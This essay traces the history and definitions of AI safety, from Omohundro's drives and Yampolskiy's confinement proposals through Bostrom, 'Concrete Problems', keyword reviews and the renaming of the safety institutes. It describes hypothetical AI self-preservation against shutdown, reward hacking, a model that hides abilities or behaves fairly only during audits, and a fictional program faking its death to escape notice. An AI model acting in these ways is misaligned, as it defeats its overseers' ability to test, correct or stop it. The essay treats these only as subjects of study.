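Omohundro called these tendencies "drives" and said they would be present "unless explicitly counteracted". He used economic theory to argue that such a system would also become more consistent. For example, if you prefer Memphis to New York, New York to Chicago, and Chicago to Memphis, you could waste petrol driving in circles for ever. A machine that examined its own design would find and remove such flaws. If it removed every inconsistency, it would behave as if it were maximising expected utility, the average value of the possible outcomes, weighted by their probabilities.

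Some made-up numbers show how strong the reason for self-preservation can be. Suppose the robot plays 10 games a day and would run for another 1,000 days if left alone, and that there is a 1 per cent chance that its owner will turn it off for good tonight:

expected loss = 0.01 × 10 × 1,000 = 100 games

That is ten days of play, so a robot that values only the number of games it plays would give up as much as ten days of chess to remove a 1 per cent chance of being shut down. But this result depends on the goal being open-ended. A robot that only aims to play tonight's game well would lose nothing by being turned off tomorrow.

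Responsible Intelligent Systems' *The fantasies around basic AI drives* (2018) objects that a chess program's goal has meaning only within the search space that its designers defined. The program chooses among chess moves, so more computing power would not make it consider guarding its plug. This is true of ordinary chess programs, and it makes Omohundro's example a little misleading. But he was talking about systems that choose among actions in the world, and Weld and Etzioni's softbot could already do that in 1994, when its options included running Unix commands and sending e-mail.

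The researcher Ben Garfinkel, whose view Burden et al. summarise, raises another objection. Nearly every possible combination of open and closed windows on an aeroplane has at least one window open, but we don't expect aeroplanes to fly that way, because designers don't choose combinations at random. Similarly, a claim that holds for almost all possible goals may not hold for the goals people build into machines. Omohundro could accept this, since he said that designers can counteract the drives. But designers would still need to know that the drives were there and how to remove them, and the shutdown problem that Soares and colleagues later analysed suggests that removing even one is hard.

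Omohundro still ended his talk by calling for systems that include human values. But people could follow his argument without agreeing on what friendliness was, and it relied on a concept AI researchers already used, the utility-maximising agent. Researchers could now ask what would stop a goal-seeking machine from protecting itself and taking resources, instead of what would make a machine hostile.

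In *The Basic AI Drives in One Sentence* (2016), Omohundro recalled that he had expected listeners to respond to this with "let's figure out how to design safe systems", but some stood up, red in the face, and screamed.

### Yampolskiy and "AI safety engineering"

Roman Yampolskiy's chapter *Artificial Intelligence Safety Engineering* (2013) proposed scientific work on safe machines "in the context of a new field we will term 'AI Safety Engineering.'" The chapter cites conference papers from October and December 2011, which fits the usual date of about 2011 for the term.

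Yampolskiy later took credit for coining "AI Safety" in 2010, but in the chapter he claims to be naming only "AI Safety Engineering". Two sentences later he mentions "a common theme in AI safety research", without explaining the phrase or claiming it as his own. He also writes that "the topic of AI safety" has slowly started to appear in mainstream publications, and suggests that advocacy by groups such as the Singularity Institute may be one reason. This reads as if the shorter phrase was already familiar. He could have introduced it himself a year earlier, but the chapter doesn't show that he did.

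His chapter is the earliest clear use of "AI safety" found so far among the writers in this circle, though someone may well have used it earlier on a mailing list or in a blog comment. Yudkowsky came close in 2001 with a chapter called "Singularity-Safing". The abstract of his book also lists "safe or uncaring" among the ways an AI might act, but it appears in a later reissue and may be newer than the book. Neither is the phrase "safe AI", which M. G. Rodd had used in 1994 for a different purpose. Nobody has established who in this circle first wrote that phrase.

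The new name came with an argument against machine ethics, whose researchers hoped to give machines the ability to make moral decisions. Yampolskiy complained that most of their papers only debated which moral theory to build in. He argued that no choice could satisfy everybody, because people don't share one set of ethical norms, and that even a machine that behaved as morally as a human would sometimes do wrong. He wanted machines to be "inherently safe and law abiding" instead.

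One of his methods was confinement, which Vinge had rejected. People would ask the machine only "safe questions", which they could have answered without it. For example, a scientist might have two possible cures for cancer, only one of which will work, and each would take three years to develop and test. If he guesses which to try first, he waits three years or six, an average of 4.5. If the machine correctly tells him which to try first, he waits three. The answer fits in a single bit, a yes or a no, which leaves little room for a hidden message.

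The method limits how much a dishonest machine can do with one answer. At worst, the machine could waste three years of the scientist's time, provided that both treatments are safe to test. But twenty yes-or-no answers have more than a million possible combinations, so a machine that answered many related questions would have much more influence over events than one that answered only one. Yampolskiy wanted trained experts to review each question, but they would also have to consider the questions together.

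He called safety under self-improvement the field's grand challenge. He wanted each generation of a self-improving machine to produce a proof of its own safety that outsiders could check, and the safeguards to still work after thousands of generations. A high probability of safety at each step wouldn't be enough. If each redesign had a 99.9 per cent chance of preserving the safeguards, the chance that they survived 1,000 redesigns would be 0.999¹⁰⁰⁰, or about 37 per cent (this calculation isn't his).

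Yampolskiy also disagreed with the institute's 2001 policy. He thought that research towards AGI was unethical and that boards of experts should review AI proposals, with bans or funding limits for the dangerous ones. Yudkowsky had written that he would rather trust the process by which the smartest researchers run the most advanced projects than a committee. Although the names may not suggest it, "Friendly AI" was associated with speeding up the technology and "AI safety engineering" with restricting it.

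The term "safety engineering" could also refer to an idea close to Friendly AI. Yampolskiy wrote *Safety Engineering for Artificial General Intelligence* with Joshua Fox (not the John Fox who worked on medical systems), a research associate of the Singularity Institute, which published the paper before changing its name. They called for safety engineering based on "maximizing for what humans value". They described any proposal to limit harm by constraining a machine's behaviour as misguided, although Yampolskiy's own chapter had recommended confinement.

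### "Alignment" and *Superintelligence*

The word "alignment" entered this literature in 2014. That November, the computer scientist Stuart Russell wrote in an online discussion at Edge that AI researchers should aim for intelligence provably aligned with human values. The same year, Nate Soares and Benja Fallenstein of MIRI published a research agenda, "Aligning Superintelligence with Human Interests". The term is hard to credit to one person because people had long talked about aligning interests or incentives in ordinary English. MIRI says only that the term came more than a decade after it began working on the subject, though it also uses the term for that earlier work.

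"Friendly" describes how a machine treats people, and Yudkowsky had to keep explaining that he didn't mean affection or human-like friendship. "Aligned" describes a relation between a machine's goals and somebody's values, which sounds more technical and is easier to put in the title of a mathematical paper. But it leaves open whose values they are, so a machine aligned with its programmers could serve them at everyone else's expense. A Friendly machine couldn't do this, because it had to be benevolent towards humanity by definition and to treat its programmers like anyone else.

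The philosopher Nick Bostrom, who had been writing about the subject for more than a decade, made it famous in the same year. In *Ethical Issues in Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, Bostrom (2003) argued that designers must give a superintelligence "human-friendly motivations", because it might become too powerful to stop. His book *Superintelligence* (2014) gathered these ideas and discussed them as "the control problem".

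Burden et al. summarise the case for danger, as it stood when the book appeared, as a short argument. AI will improve in a sudden jump and produce a goal-directed system that can dominate the world. Almost any goal would lead such a system to cause an existential catastrophe, largely for the reasons Omohundro gave, which Bostrom called "instrumental convergence". So unless people design the system very carefully, building it will end in catastrophe. Later researchers questioned the sudden jump in particular, but Burden et al. think the argument doesn't need it, since people could also lose control to machines that improved gradually.

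Bostrom's best-known example is a machine that turns the Earth into a paperclip factory because its goal is to make as many paperclips as possible. Asking it to make exactly one million paperclips and then shut down would not solve the problem, because the machine can never be completely certain that it has counted correctly. If each count has an independent 1 in 1,000 chance of being wrong, the chance that two counts are both wrong is 1 in a million, and the chance that three are all wrong is 1 in a billion. The chance never reaches zero, so a machine that maximises the probability of success always has a reason to count again and to build more counting equipment. Its designers could tell it to stop at 99 per cent confidence, but they would have to foresee the problem.

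Bostrom also defended the "orthogonality thesis", which holds that any level of intelligence can be combined with any goal. Steven Pinker draws nearly the same distinction, between being smart and wanting something, and infers that a clever machine needn't want power. But Bostrom concludes that such a machine needn't want anything good, and he uses instrumental convergence to explain why it might seek power even if power isn't its goal.

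Bill Gates and Elon Musk praised the book, and the press covered it widely. Burden et al. say that this publicity may have contributed to the growth in research and funding that followed. Its effect is uncertain because AI was changing at the same time. From 2012, larger neural networks began to do much better at recognising images and playing games, which gave people a separate reason to take advanced AI seriously.

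### "Concrete Problems in AI Safety"

In June 2016 Dario Amodei, Chris Olah and four colleagues from Google, OpenAI, Stanford and Berkeley published "Concrete Problems in AI Safety". They wrote about accidents, by which they meant unintended and harmful behaviour that results from the poor design of AI systems. They illustrated most of their five problems with a robot that cleans offices:

1. **Avoiding negative side effects.** The robot should not knock over a vase because that lets it clean faster.
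2. **Avoiding reward hacking.** If it gets a reward for seeing no mess, it should not simply close its eyes or cover the mess up.
3. **Scalable oversight.** It should behave properly even though people can't check every decision, such as whether an object on the floor is rubbish or somebody's phone.
4. **Safe exploration.** It may experiment with ways of mopping, but not by putting a wet mop in an electrical socket.
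5. **Robustness to distributional shift.** It should recognise when what it learned in an office may be dangerous on a factory floor.

None of these problems requires a superintelligent machine. The first resembles the one Weld and Etzioni tackled in 1994, and engineers who had watched their robots fail outside tidy rooms would have recognised the last. Omohundro, who belonged to this circle, had described an earlier example of reward hacking, in which a chess robot increases the register counting its wins instead of playing. He thought designers could avoid this by stating the goal in terms of what they want to happen in the world, which is sensible but hard to do when the robot detects the world only through its sensors.

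The change from Friendly AI was mostly in scale and method. Yudkowsky had started with a mind far beyond human level and worked back to what its designers would need, whereas Amodei and colleagues started with learning systems that already existed or soon would, and suggested experiments that a graduate student could run.

### Krueger's account of why the name spread

David Krueger, an AI researcher and a founding research director of the British government's AI safety institute, writes in *"Alignment" and "Safety", part one* (2026) that people adopted the term "AI safety" around 2015. He sees this as an effort to make work on existential risk look legitimate by broadening it to include problems such as stopping self-driving cars from crashing. He gives "Concrete Problems in AI Safety" as an example.

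Krueger's date of 2015 is too late for the first use of "AI safety". Yampolskiy had used the phrase in print by 2013. An interviewer from the Singularity Institute, which had by then changed its name, asked him why machine ethics was "the wrong approach for AI safety". Muehlhauser, who ran the institute at the time, used the phrase again in 2014 when he interviewed John Fox. But Krueger says "adopted", which could refer to when the term became common, and 2015 is quite plausible for that.

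He also seems to be right that the meaning widened. In his 2013 chapter, Yampolskiy saw no ethical problem with programs that sort mail or check spelling, and reserved his warnings for AGI. By 2016, Yampolskiy and Spellchecker were applying "AI safety" to narrow systems too, and rated their failures as moderately serious, like those in cybersecurity. "Concrete Problems" widened it further, to ordinary cleaning robots. Rodd had already used "safe AI" for everyday industrial equipment two decades earlier, but there is no sign that anyone in 2016 was thinking of him.

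The motive for widening the subject is harder to establish. The subject did lack respectability, as the anger of Omohundro's listeners suggests, and Yampolskiy openly hoped that mainstream journals and practising computer scientists would accept it. But he expected to gain that acceptance through proofs and experiments, and he didn't propose adding car crashes to the subject. Amodei and colleagues said they avoided extreme scenarios because discussing them can lead to imprecise speculation. That is a scientific reason, though a writer who wanted to reassure sceptical colleagues might have given it too. Someone who believed that a cleaning robot and a superintelligence could fail in the same way would also have widened the subject, even if it had already been respectable.

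Krueger also has a stake in the question. He co-wrote *ARCHES*, the 2020 research agenda with "Human Existential Safety" in its title, and he says people popularised the phrase "AI existential safety" to resist the dilution he describes. His earlier writing suggests that the dilution was incomplete. In his 2021 doctoral thesis, which he quotes, he wrote that "AI safety" had until recently been the most common term for technical work on reducing existential risk from AI.

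Even so, some people had adopted the broader meaning of "AI safety" by the time Krueger joined the British institute. He recalls that Yarin Gal, his fellow research director there, applied that label to himself but not "AI existential safety", the cause it originally stood for.

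## Whether "AI safety" names one subject or several

AI safety can have a single starting date only if it is one subject. Rodd's colleagues wanted expert systems they could trust to run a plant, while Yudkowsky wanted a superhuman machine that would be good to humanity. These may have been early parts of one subject, or two subjects with separate starting dates that later came to share a name. Researchers have tried to settle this by counting papers, tracing how the meaning of "safety" has changed, and arguing about what the subject ought to include.

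### A review of 383 papers

Public discussion often treats AI safety as the effort to prevent human extinction. Gyevnar and Kasirzadeh (2025), in *AI Safety for Everyone*, compared this picture with published research, most of it peer-reviewed. They searched two large academic databases, Web of Science and Scopus, for papers whose title, abstract or keywords contained all of the following:

- a term for AI, such as "machine learning"
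- a word beginning with "safe", "robust" or "align"
- a word connected with designing, training, operating or removing a system, such as "model" or "data"

The researchers found 2,666 papers in a search they finished on 1 November 2023, and another 117 by following citations from 11 influential papers, including "Concrete Problems in AI Safety". They then read the abstracts and full texts and removed papers that weren't mainly about AI, didn't give a need for safe AI as a motive, or applied only to one narrow use. That left 383, or about one in seven.

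Gyevnar and Kasirzadeh sorted these papers into eight types of risk, given here with the most common first:

1. **Noise and outliers.** Wrong labels or corrupted inputs lead a system to make mistakes.
2. **Lack of monitoring.** People can't see what a system is doing, or why.
3. **Misspecification.** The designers misunderstood what the system was for, or chose an unsuitable model.
4. **Lack of control.** An agent's goals don't match people's preferences.
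5. **Unsafe exploration.** An agent tries something dangerous while learning.
6. **Adversarial attacks.** Somebody tampers with the inputs or the training data.
7. **Changing conditions.** The world stops resembling the training data.
8. **Undesirable behaviour.** A machine bypasses its reward signal, for example, or resists correction. The papers that directly discuss existential risk are in this group.

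In a later article, *From Doomsday to Due Diligence*, Kasirzadeh (2025) wrote that only "a very small fraction" of the papers dealt explicitly with extinction. About two-thirds proposed or tested a concrete way to reduce some risk.

Gyevnar and Kasirzadeh concluded in their review that dividing the subject into near-term and existential concerns "may oversimplify" it, because both involve the same technical problems. One example is corrigibility, a system's openness to correction by people, which matters for a robot in a laboratory today and for a future machine cleverer than its makers. They would like people to see AI safety as a continuation of older work on the safety of aircraft, medicines and power stations, though they say they don't mean to diminish the importance of existential risk.

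### What a keyword search can show

The review is good evidence that researchers do a great deal of work on making present AI systems reliable, so not all AI safety research is about extinction. But the review is weaker evidence about what "AI safety" means, because its search terms partly determined which research counted as AI safety.

"Robust" is the clearest example. Statisticians have long used the word for methods that tolerate bad data, so a search for it finds many papers on that subject, and noise and outliers came top. Under that heading, the review cites a paper about recognising names in text when some of the training labels are wrong. That work may well help to make a system safer, but that doesn't mean the people who wrote it belong to the same field as Yudkowsky. A search for the exact phrase "AI safety" would have avoided this problem but missed engineers who did relevant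 work under another name.

The proportion of papers about extinction also depends on which sources are counted. Gyevnar and Kasirzadeh acknowledge that they left out most papers that had not been peer reviewed, as well as online forums such as LessWrong and the AI Alignment Forum, where much of the discussion takes place. If, for illustration, 10 of the 383 papers were about extinction, the share would be 2.6 per cent. Adding 300 forum essays on extinction would raise it to 310 out of 683, or 45 per cent, even though people were still working on the same things.

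Sorting the papers requires judgement as well. Weld and Etzioni's paper on the First Law of Robotics is about planning for their softbot, but the review cites it, in a 2009 reprint, alongside philosophical work on the theorised risks of artificial general intelligence. One misplaced paper hardly affects the totals, but it shows how easily a reader can mistake an old text for part of a later debate.

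Another count gave a very different result. Roytburg and Miller (2025), in *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research*, started with 102,329 papers from twelve conferences between 2020 and 2025. They matched these against 114 safety keywords and 102 ethics keywords, used a language model to remove irrelevant papers, and kept 6,442. Of these, 44.6 per cent matched only safety keywords, 45.9 per cent matched only ethics keywords, and 9.5 per cent matched both. Among co-authors, 83.1 per cent of collaborations were within safety or within ethics, rather than between the two.

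Each study's result was close to the assumption built into its search. Gyevnar and Kasirzadeh used one list of words and found one broad field, while Roytburg and Miller used two lists and found two. Roytburg and Miller's result also concerns who writes papers with whom, so it is not just a product of the lists. They repeatedly shuffled the labels at random and found that the real network was more divided than chance would explain. Even so, 51 per cent of the authors with at least two papers had used words from both lists, so the division is less clean than the headline figure suggests.

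The two studies can both be right if separate communities work on overlapping problems. This was already happening in the 1990s and 2000s, when control engineers and the writers around the Singularity Institute both worried about machines that follow their specifications instead of doing what people want. There is little sign that either group read the other's work.

### Concept creep

Fearnley and Habli (2025), in *Concept Creep in Safe Artificial Intelligence*, looked at the meaning of "safety". They borrowed the term "concept creep" from the psychologist Nick Haslam, who used it in 2016 for the gradual widening of ideas about harm. In the 1970s, for example, psychologists used "bullying" for repeated, intentional aggression by a more powerful child. The word later spread "horizontally" to new situations, such as offices and the internet, and "vertically" to milder acts, including one-off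 or unintended ones.

Fearnley and Habli start from the definition common in safety science, which is close to the ISO/IEC one of 1990 but also counts damage to the environment as harm. They argue that "safety" in AI has since spread in both directions:

- **Horizontally**, to new kinds of harm. One example is a program that unfairly rejects loan or job applicants because of their race or gender. Another is a superintelligent machine that escapes human control.
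- **Vertically**, to milder harm. Safety engineers already counted severe psychological injury, such as trauma. Researchers now also count the anxiety or isolation that a social media feed or a chatbot may cause.

Fearnley and Habli see benefits in this. People who assess a system for many kinds of harm are more likely to notice how one harm makes another worse. Developers may also write better safety cases, which are structured arguments, backed by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a particular use. A developer who claims that a chatbot is safe now has to specify which harms the claim covers, partly because the meaning of "safe" is no longer clear on its own.

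The drawbacks of a vague term that Fearnley and Habli describe include overload and quarrels. After the British government's AI Safety Summit in 2023, the philosopher John Tasioulas complained that its declaration had stretched safety to cover "pretty much all values under the sun". The journalist Reed Albergotti asked readers to imagine making the American workplace safety agency responsible for discrimination and layoffs as well. A vague term also makes it easier for companies to present ordinary improvements in their models as progress on safety, a practice critics call "safetywashing". Fearnley and Habli don't say whether the drawbacks outweigh the benefits.

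Their account fits the hiring example better than it fits extinction. A machine that killed everybody would harm human health, so extinction is a more severe case of an old category of harm, not a new one. Haslam's vertical creep doesn't cover it either, because it describes only expansion to milder harms. Fearnley and Habli reply that existential risk also includes the loss of human agency. That does seem to be a new kind of harm for engineers, though Butler had worried about it in 1863.

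Accounts of the creep also differ in which meaning they put first. Fearnley and Habli start with engineering and treat existential risk as a later addition. David Krueger, in the account of the name's spread described earlier, starts with existential risk and treats car crashes as the addition. Both can be right because they are tracing different expressions. Engineers had used "safety" for decades before anyone applied it to superintelligence, but the writers who made "AI safety" the name of a field had superintelligence in mind from the beginning.

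### The narrow view

On the narrow view, AI safety is about existential risk, and people added everything else later. The historical case for this is fairly strong. *AI Development for the Public Interest* (2021) describes AI safety as a young field that arose to confront the danger of extinction, and observes that engineers seldom deal with concerns on that scale. Harding and Kirk-Giannini reject the narrow view but accept that this definition is as old as the phrase "AI safety".

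A supporter of the narrow view can argue better from method than from history, because history can't settle what a word should mean now. Yampolskiy and Spellchecker warned that a superintelligent machine's first failure could leave no chance of recovery. If so, researchers have to work out in advance how machines that don't yet exist might fail, which takes different skills and evidence from studying failures in existing machines. Using one name for both kinds of work could lead a government to hire experts in one and believe it had covered the other.

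Kasirzadeh answers a related argument, that repairs to today's systems won't carry over to superintelligence, by pointing out that safety engineering has always advanced in small steps. Early aircraft inspections became today's strict rules through decades of learning from failures. But this answer assumes that people survive each failure and can correct the cause, which the narrow view doubts. The disagreement is therefore partly about facts. The aviation model should work fairly well if a series of smaller AI accidents provides warning, but not if people can't recover from the first serious failure.

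Krueger (2026) instead appeals to the stakes, arguing in *Mitigating the Risk of Extinction Ought to Be an Overriding Priority* that other efforts to make society resilient are meaningless if humanity dies out. That is a reason to spend more on preventing extinction, but not a reason to exclude other work from the field. A doctor can think cancer the most urgent disease and still count research on other diseases as medicine.

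### The broad view

Harding and Kirk-Giannini defend the broad view that a research project belongs to AI safety if and only if it aims to prevent or reduce harm from AI systems. It doesn't matter how large the harm is, when it might happen, or whether the researchers use engineering methods. This usage is now common outside the laboratories too. Careful Industries' *The AI Safety Paradox* (2026), a literature review for a safety charity, includes algorithmic bias in its glossary.

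Harding and Kirk-Giannini's best argument is that large and small harms often have the same cause. A language model can produce both hate speech and instructions for a bomb because its training text contained such material. Researchers who study only one may miss what they could learn from the other. The narrow view also makes it hard to explain why so much of what everyone calls AI safety research consists of experiments on present systems. They point out that two papers could report similar experiments, but on that view only the one whose introduction mentioned future catastrophe would clearly qualify as AI safety.

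They also argue that the broad view would lead to less harm, because a community that followed it would choose projects purely by how much harm they were likely to prevent. Work on catastrophe would still come first if it had the most merit, though they suspect it would not. This argument is less convincing because it compares a community that judges every project correctly with others that consider only some kinds of project, so the first is bound to do better. Real funders can measure the effect of reducing bias in a hiring program much more easily than the effect of making extinction slightly less likely, and they may favour whatever they can measure.

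Harding and Kirk-Giannini's broad view of AI safety still excludes research on whether a company or government has the right to use AI to exercise power over people, on justice for people a system has already harmed, and on using AI to improve people's lives. Their definition also depends on the researcher's aim. A method for handling bad data would count as AI safety if its inventor wanted to prevent accidents, but not if she only wanted a more accurate program.

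The two views give the subject different starting dates. On the broad view, engineers who tried to make expert systems safe in the late 1980s were already doing AI safety research, whatever they called it. On the narrow view they weren't, and the subject begins with the people who studied loss of control.

### Three hard cases

The table applies both views, and the safety science definition that Fearnley and Habli start from, to three cases.

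| Case | Narrow view | Broad view | Safety science definition |
|---|---|---|---|
| A hiring program unfairly rejects women | No | Yes | No, because it causes no injury or damage |
| A self-driving car hits a pedestrian | No | Yes | Yes |
| A model hides a dangerous ability from its evaluators | Yes, if the ability could contribute to an existential catastrophe | Yes | Yes, if the ability could cause injury or damage |

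The hiring program is the hardest case for keeping the ordinary meaning of "safety", because few people would call such a program unsafe, though nearly everyone would call it unfair. The Ada Lovelace Institute, a British research organisation, nevertheless classed both discriminatory hiring algorithms and self-driving car crashes as accidental harms in 2023. The broad view includes research on preventing the discrimination, but not research on compensating the rejected applicants, which is a matter of justice.

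Engineers can easily treat a self-driving car crash as a safety problem, but it is harder to place under the narrow view, because it threatens only the people on the road. If the car failed because the street didn't resemble its training data, though, a more powerful system might fail in the same way. "Concrete Problems in AI Safety" (Amodei et al., 2016) lists this cause among its five problems. A supporter of the narrow view could therefore study the crash for what it reveals about later machines, without counting the crash itself as part of the subject.

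**The deceptive model** matters on every view, because it undermines the evidence for all the others. Engineers test a system and assume it will behave similarly in use. Suppose the hiring program could recognise an audit and treated women fairly only during one. No test of its decisions would reveal the discrimination. Researchers would have to look inside the program, and Harding and Kirk-Giannini note that people worried about deception and people worried about discrimination both have reasons to want methods for doing this.

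### From "safety" to "security"

While academics were debating how far to extend "safety", two governments dropped the word from the names of their institutes. On 14 February 2025 Peter Kyle, the British technology secretary, announced that the AI Safety Institute would become the AI Security Institute. In a letter published by UK Parliament (2025), he said the new name reflected a focus on serious risks such as chemical and biological weapons, cyber-attacks, fraud and child sexual abuse. The institute would not focus on bias or freedom of speech.

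Officials presented the new name as a sign of continuity. Kyle said in a written statement, also published by UK Parliament, that it better reflected priorities the team had always had. Ian Hogarth, who chaired the institute, said much the same, according to Fortune (2025). But the institute's stated remit did change, even if most of its work may not have. The Independent reported that when Rishi Sunak, then prime minister, set up the institute in 2023, he wanted it to explore everything from bias and misinformation to the most extreme risks. Fearnley and Habli add that the institute had counted biased outputs and systemic discrimination as relevant to safety.

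Critics objected mainly to the loss of this social side. Michael Birtwistle of the Ada Lovelace Institute said he was "deeply concerned", according to The Independent's *Experts ‘deeply concerned’ as Government agency drops focus on bias in AI*. Full Fact, a fact-checking charity, called the change disappointing, according to UKTN's *AI Safety Institute rebrand is a downgrade of ethics standards* (2025). Krueger's account in *"Alignment" and "Safety", part one* suggests that the term's breadth made it easier to attack. He writes that the Trump administration and technology companies used the association between "AI safety" and bias to dismiss worries about unemployment and extinction as well, and that this led some people to change the name to "AI security".

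"Safety" and "security" also mean different things. *AI Safety vs. AI Security* defines AI safety as avoiding unintended harm and treats security as a separate matter. If its name were taken literally, a security institute would deal with criminals, terrorists and hostile states. The hiring program and the car crash would fall outside its work, because neither involved an attack. Loss of control would be a doubtful case, since the danger would come from the system itself rather than from an enemy using it. All the examples in Kyle's letter are things that people might do with AI, although he insisted that the institute's work wouldn't change.

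The United States went further in June 2025, when Howard Lutnick, the commerce secretary, announced plans to turn its AI Safety Institute into the Center for AI Standards and Innovation. Broadband Breakfast's *AI Safety Institute Renamed Center for AI Standards and Innovation* (2025) quotes him as saying the center would focus on "demonstrable risks", such as cyber-attacks and biological and chemical weapons. The word "demonstrable" could exclude much of what people who take the narrow view worry about most, because nobody can yet demonstrate how a machine far cleverer than people would behave.

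## What makes a discipline, and when AI safety became one

A discipline takes years to form, and people disagree about which stage counts as its beginning. Choosing between the broad and the narrow view of AI safety doesn't settle when it began. Two people who both think the subject is about preventing extinction could still date it differently, one from 1863 if they look for the first idea, and the other from 2014 if they look for an organised body of research.

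### Five tests

Scholars who study disciplines don't agree on how to define one. Krishnan (2009), in *What Are Academic Disciplines?*, lists six characteristics: an object of research, a body of specialist knowledge about it, theories that organise that knowledge, a technical language, research methods, and an institutional form such as university departments and professional associations. He thinks the institutions may matter most, because without them a discipline can't train its next generation. In a review of research on disciplines, Björn Hammarfelt adds control over journals and conferences, and stresses control over degrees and jobs.

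For AI safety, these lists reduce to five tests:

1. Researchers work on a shared problem.
2. They accept common methods for working on it.
3. They have their own journals or conferences.
4. Employers pay people to do the work, and somebody trains newcomers.
5. Later papers build on earlier ones.

Technical language is not among the criteria for a discipline here because it would mislead. The title of M. G. Rodd's 1994 paper contained the words "safe AI", but that doesn't connect Rodd with the people who used similar words about superintelligence.

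A subject can pass these tests to varying degrees. Krishnan points out that English literature has neither a unifying method nor a stable object of research, yet universities treat it as a discipline. He suggests that the more characteristics of a discipline a subject has, the more likely it is to be one. Hammarfelt describes a stricter definition by the sociologist Jerry Jacobs, which requires degree-granting departments at many universities and makes even astronomy a doubtful case. By that standard, AI safety isn't a discipline yet.

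The table applies the five tests to the usual candidates.

| Candidate | Shared problem | Methods | Own venues | Posts and training | Papers that build on one another |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1863: Butler | Partly, among a few scattered writers | No | No | No | No |
| 1950s and 1960s: Turing, Wiener, Good | Partly | No | No | No | Hardly; they mention one another |
| 1990s: control and safety engineers | Yes | Partly; existing methods fit AI badly | Partly, within engineering | Yes, as engineers | Partly |
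| 2000: the Singularity Institute | Yes | Hardly | Web pages and mailing lists | A few posts, no formal training | Hardly |
| 2014 to 2016 | Yes, though people dispute how far it extends | Partly; more experiments | Workshops inside larger conferences | Posts at centres and companies, little formal training | Yes, increasingly |

The engineers came closer to forming a discipline than the Singularity Institute did. They had salaries, conferences and a duty to convince regulators, while hardly anyone outside the institute was writing about Friendly AI. But the engineers' jobs and conferences belonged to control and safety engineering, where AI was one more technology to assess, so their work was a specialism within an older discipline.

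The 2000s seem a better date for the start of a field, since Harding and Kirk-Giannini say a field requires only a cohesive community of researchers, but 2000 itself is early. According to *Timeline of AI safety*, the Future of Humanity Institute opened at Oxford in 2005, and the blog that led to LessWrong, an important discussion site for AI safety, started in November 2006.

### Ideas with no founder

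Luke Muehlhauser's 2012 post *AI Risk & Opportunity* gives a timeline with no founding moment. He wrote that the ideas grew and changed as they "passed from mind to mind over the course of many decades", rather than coming all at once to "a Few Great Men".

He had good evidence that the ideas are old. Several of the main arguments in Bostrom's *Superintelligence* were in print by 1993, some of them in novels. Thomas J. Ryan's *The Adolescence of P-1* (1977), for example, is about a program that breaks into computers and learns to improve its own intelligence. It comes to want to preserve itself and acquire resources, then fakes its own death so that it can grow in secret. Thirty years later, Omohundro argued that AI systems would tend to develop both goals. If a subject consists of its ideas, the Singularity Institute didn't start this one.

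The weak point in Muehlhauser's history is its claim that the ideas passed from one person to another. He mostly supplies dates and quotations and lists later writers under "see also", which shows that he noticed a likeness but not that anyone borrowed the ideas. When a reader doubted that the post had been worth his time, Muehlhauser replied that such a history helps people judge how often others reach these conclusions independently. If that happens often, the ideas spread from person to person less than he suggested.

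Some of the best evidence may also be out of reach. The extropians, people who hoped that technology would overcome human limits, started a mailing list in 1991. Muehlhauser says that its members proposed many of the ideas that Bostrom, Yudkowsky and others later developed in public, so the list is the most likely place for ideas to have passed from one person to another. But the subscribers had agreed to keep the early discussions private, and he could collect posts only from 1998 onwards, though a reader found some from 1996 and 1997.

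Another reader complained that the timeline left out everyone who doubted the danger. Muehlhauser asked for critics from before 1993, and the reader offered none. There was at least one. Arthur Samuel published a refutation of Wiener's article in *Science* in 1960, the same year as the article, although he was answering Wiener and not the idea of an intelligence explosion. The omission matters because a literature grows partly through disagreement, and readers can't tell from a list of people who raised the alarm whether anyone answered them.

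### Three eras

Burden et al. divide the history of AI existential safety into three eras by how people worked. Until about 2000, they write, nearly all the work was speculation. In the second era, researchers modelled advanced AI as a rational agent and reasoned about it with decision theory. They also formed online communities and research centres and settled on common terms. The third era began shortly after *Superintelligence* appeared in 2014. By then neural networks were improving quickly, which gave researchers real systems to test and attracted money and talent. Burden et al. conclude that "a formalised academic discipline has coalesced" out of the early worries.

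The best support for this is that researchers in the third era used one another's results. One line of work addresses how to supervise an AI on a task too large for a person to check. Paul Christiano and colleagues proposed splitting the task into pieces that a person can check, training an AI on the pieces and then combining them. Leike and colleagues developed a version of this method, and Wu and colleagues applied it to summarising books, where a person can judge a summary of a few pages without reading the whole book.

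Researchers also built shared tests. *AI Safety Gridworlds* is a set of very simple artificial environments that expose problems such as side effects and reward hacking, and the leading learning algorithms of the time did badly in them. SafeLife uses a richer environment to measure side effects. Some researchers then penalised agents for the size of their impact on their surroundings, which helped on some tests. Weld and Etzioni had worked on side effects in 1994, but almost nobody had followed up their work. By the late 2010s, researchers could compare a new method with other people's.

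The earlier boundary, at 2000, is less convincing. Burden et al. themselves report that Yudkowsky considers most of his work from before 2002 obsolete, including *Creating Friendly AI*. With its first long work discarded, the literature had not yet begun to accumulate. The more formal papers in their account, by Omohundro, Bostrom and Soares, came later.

Burden et al. also don't say in which year the subject became a discipline, or by what test. Their survey suggests that it had not settled on a method. Some researchers experiment on present neural networks. MIRI doubts that anyone can align such networks on the current path, so in its work on "embedded agency" it seeks a mathematical theory of how an AI relates to its environment. Burden et al. think the theory may well come too late. A field can be a discipline without an agreed method, since Hammarfelt notes that many disciplines contain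 rival ways of doing research, but the disagreement justifies only a "partly" in the table.

*Timeline of AI safety* gives nearly the same date for a different reason. It begins its "mainstreaming" period in 2013, when the subject separated from transhumanism, the movement to enhance human beings with technology, and gained new organisations and funders. The date is more credible because a history of methods and a history of institutions agree on it, though both come from people close to the subject and contain little about the engineers.

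### The engineers' claim

Ruess and Burton write in *Safe AI* that the challenge of safe AI is "not exactly new". They cite Rodd's 1994 keynote and suggest that the challenge may go back to Turing in the early 1950s.

The engineers' case rests on a continuity of work that is missing between Butler and Yudkowsky. In 1988 John Rushby asked how to get the benefits of AI techniques without their unpredictable behaviour, and Ruess and Burton still treat this as the central question. The practical advice has hardly changed either. In 2000 Chris Harper advised engineers to leave the AI out, or to fit a conventional device that could block a dangerous action. Ruess and Burton discuss similar options for a car that uses AI to decide when to brake in an emergency. One is to add a monitor, built by traditional methods, that checks each action the AI proposes and hands control to a simpler system if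 the action looks unsafe. Another is to go back to ordinary control techniques.

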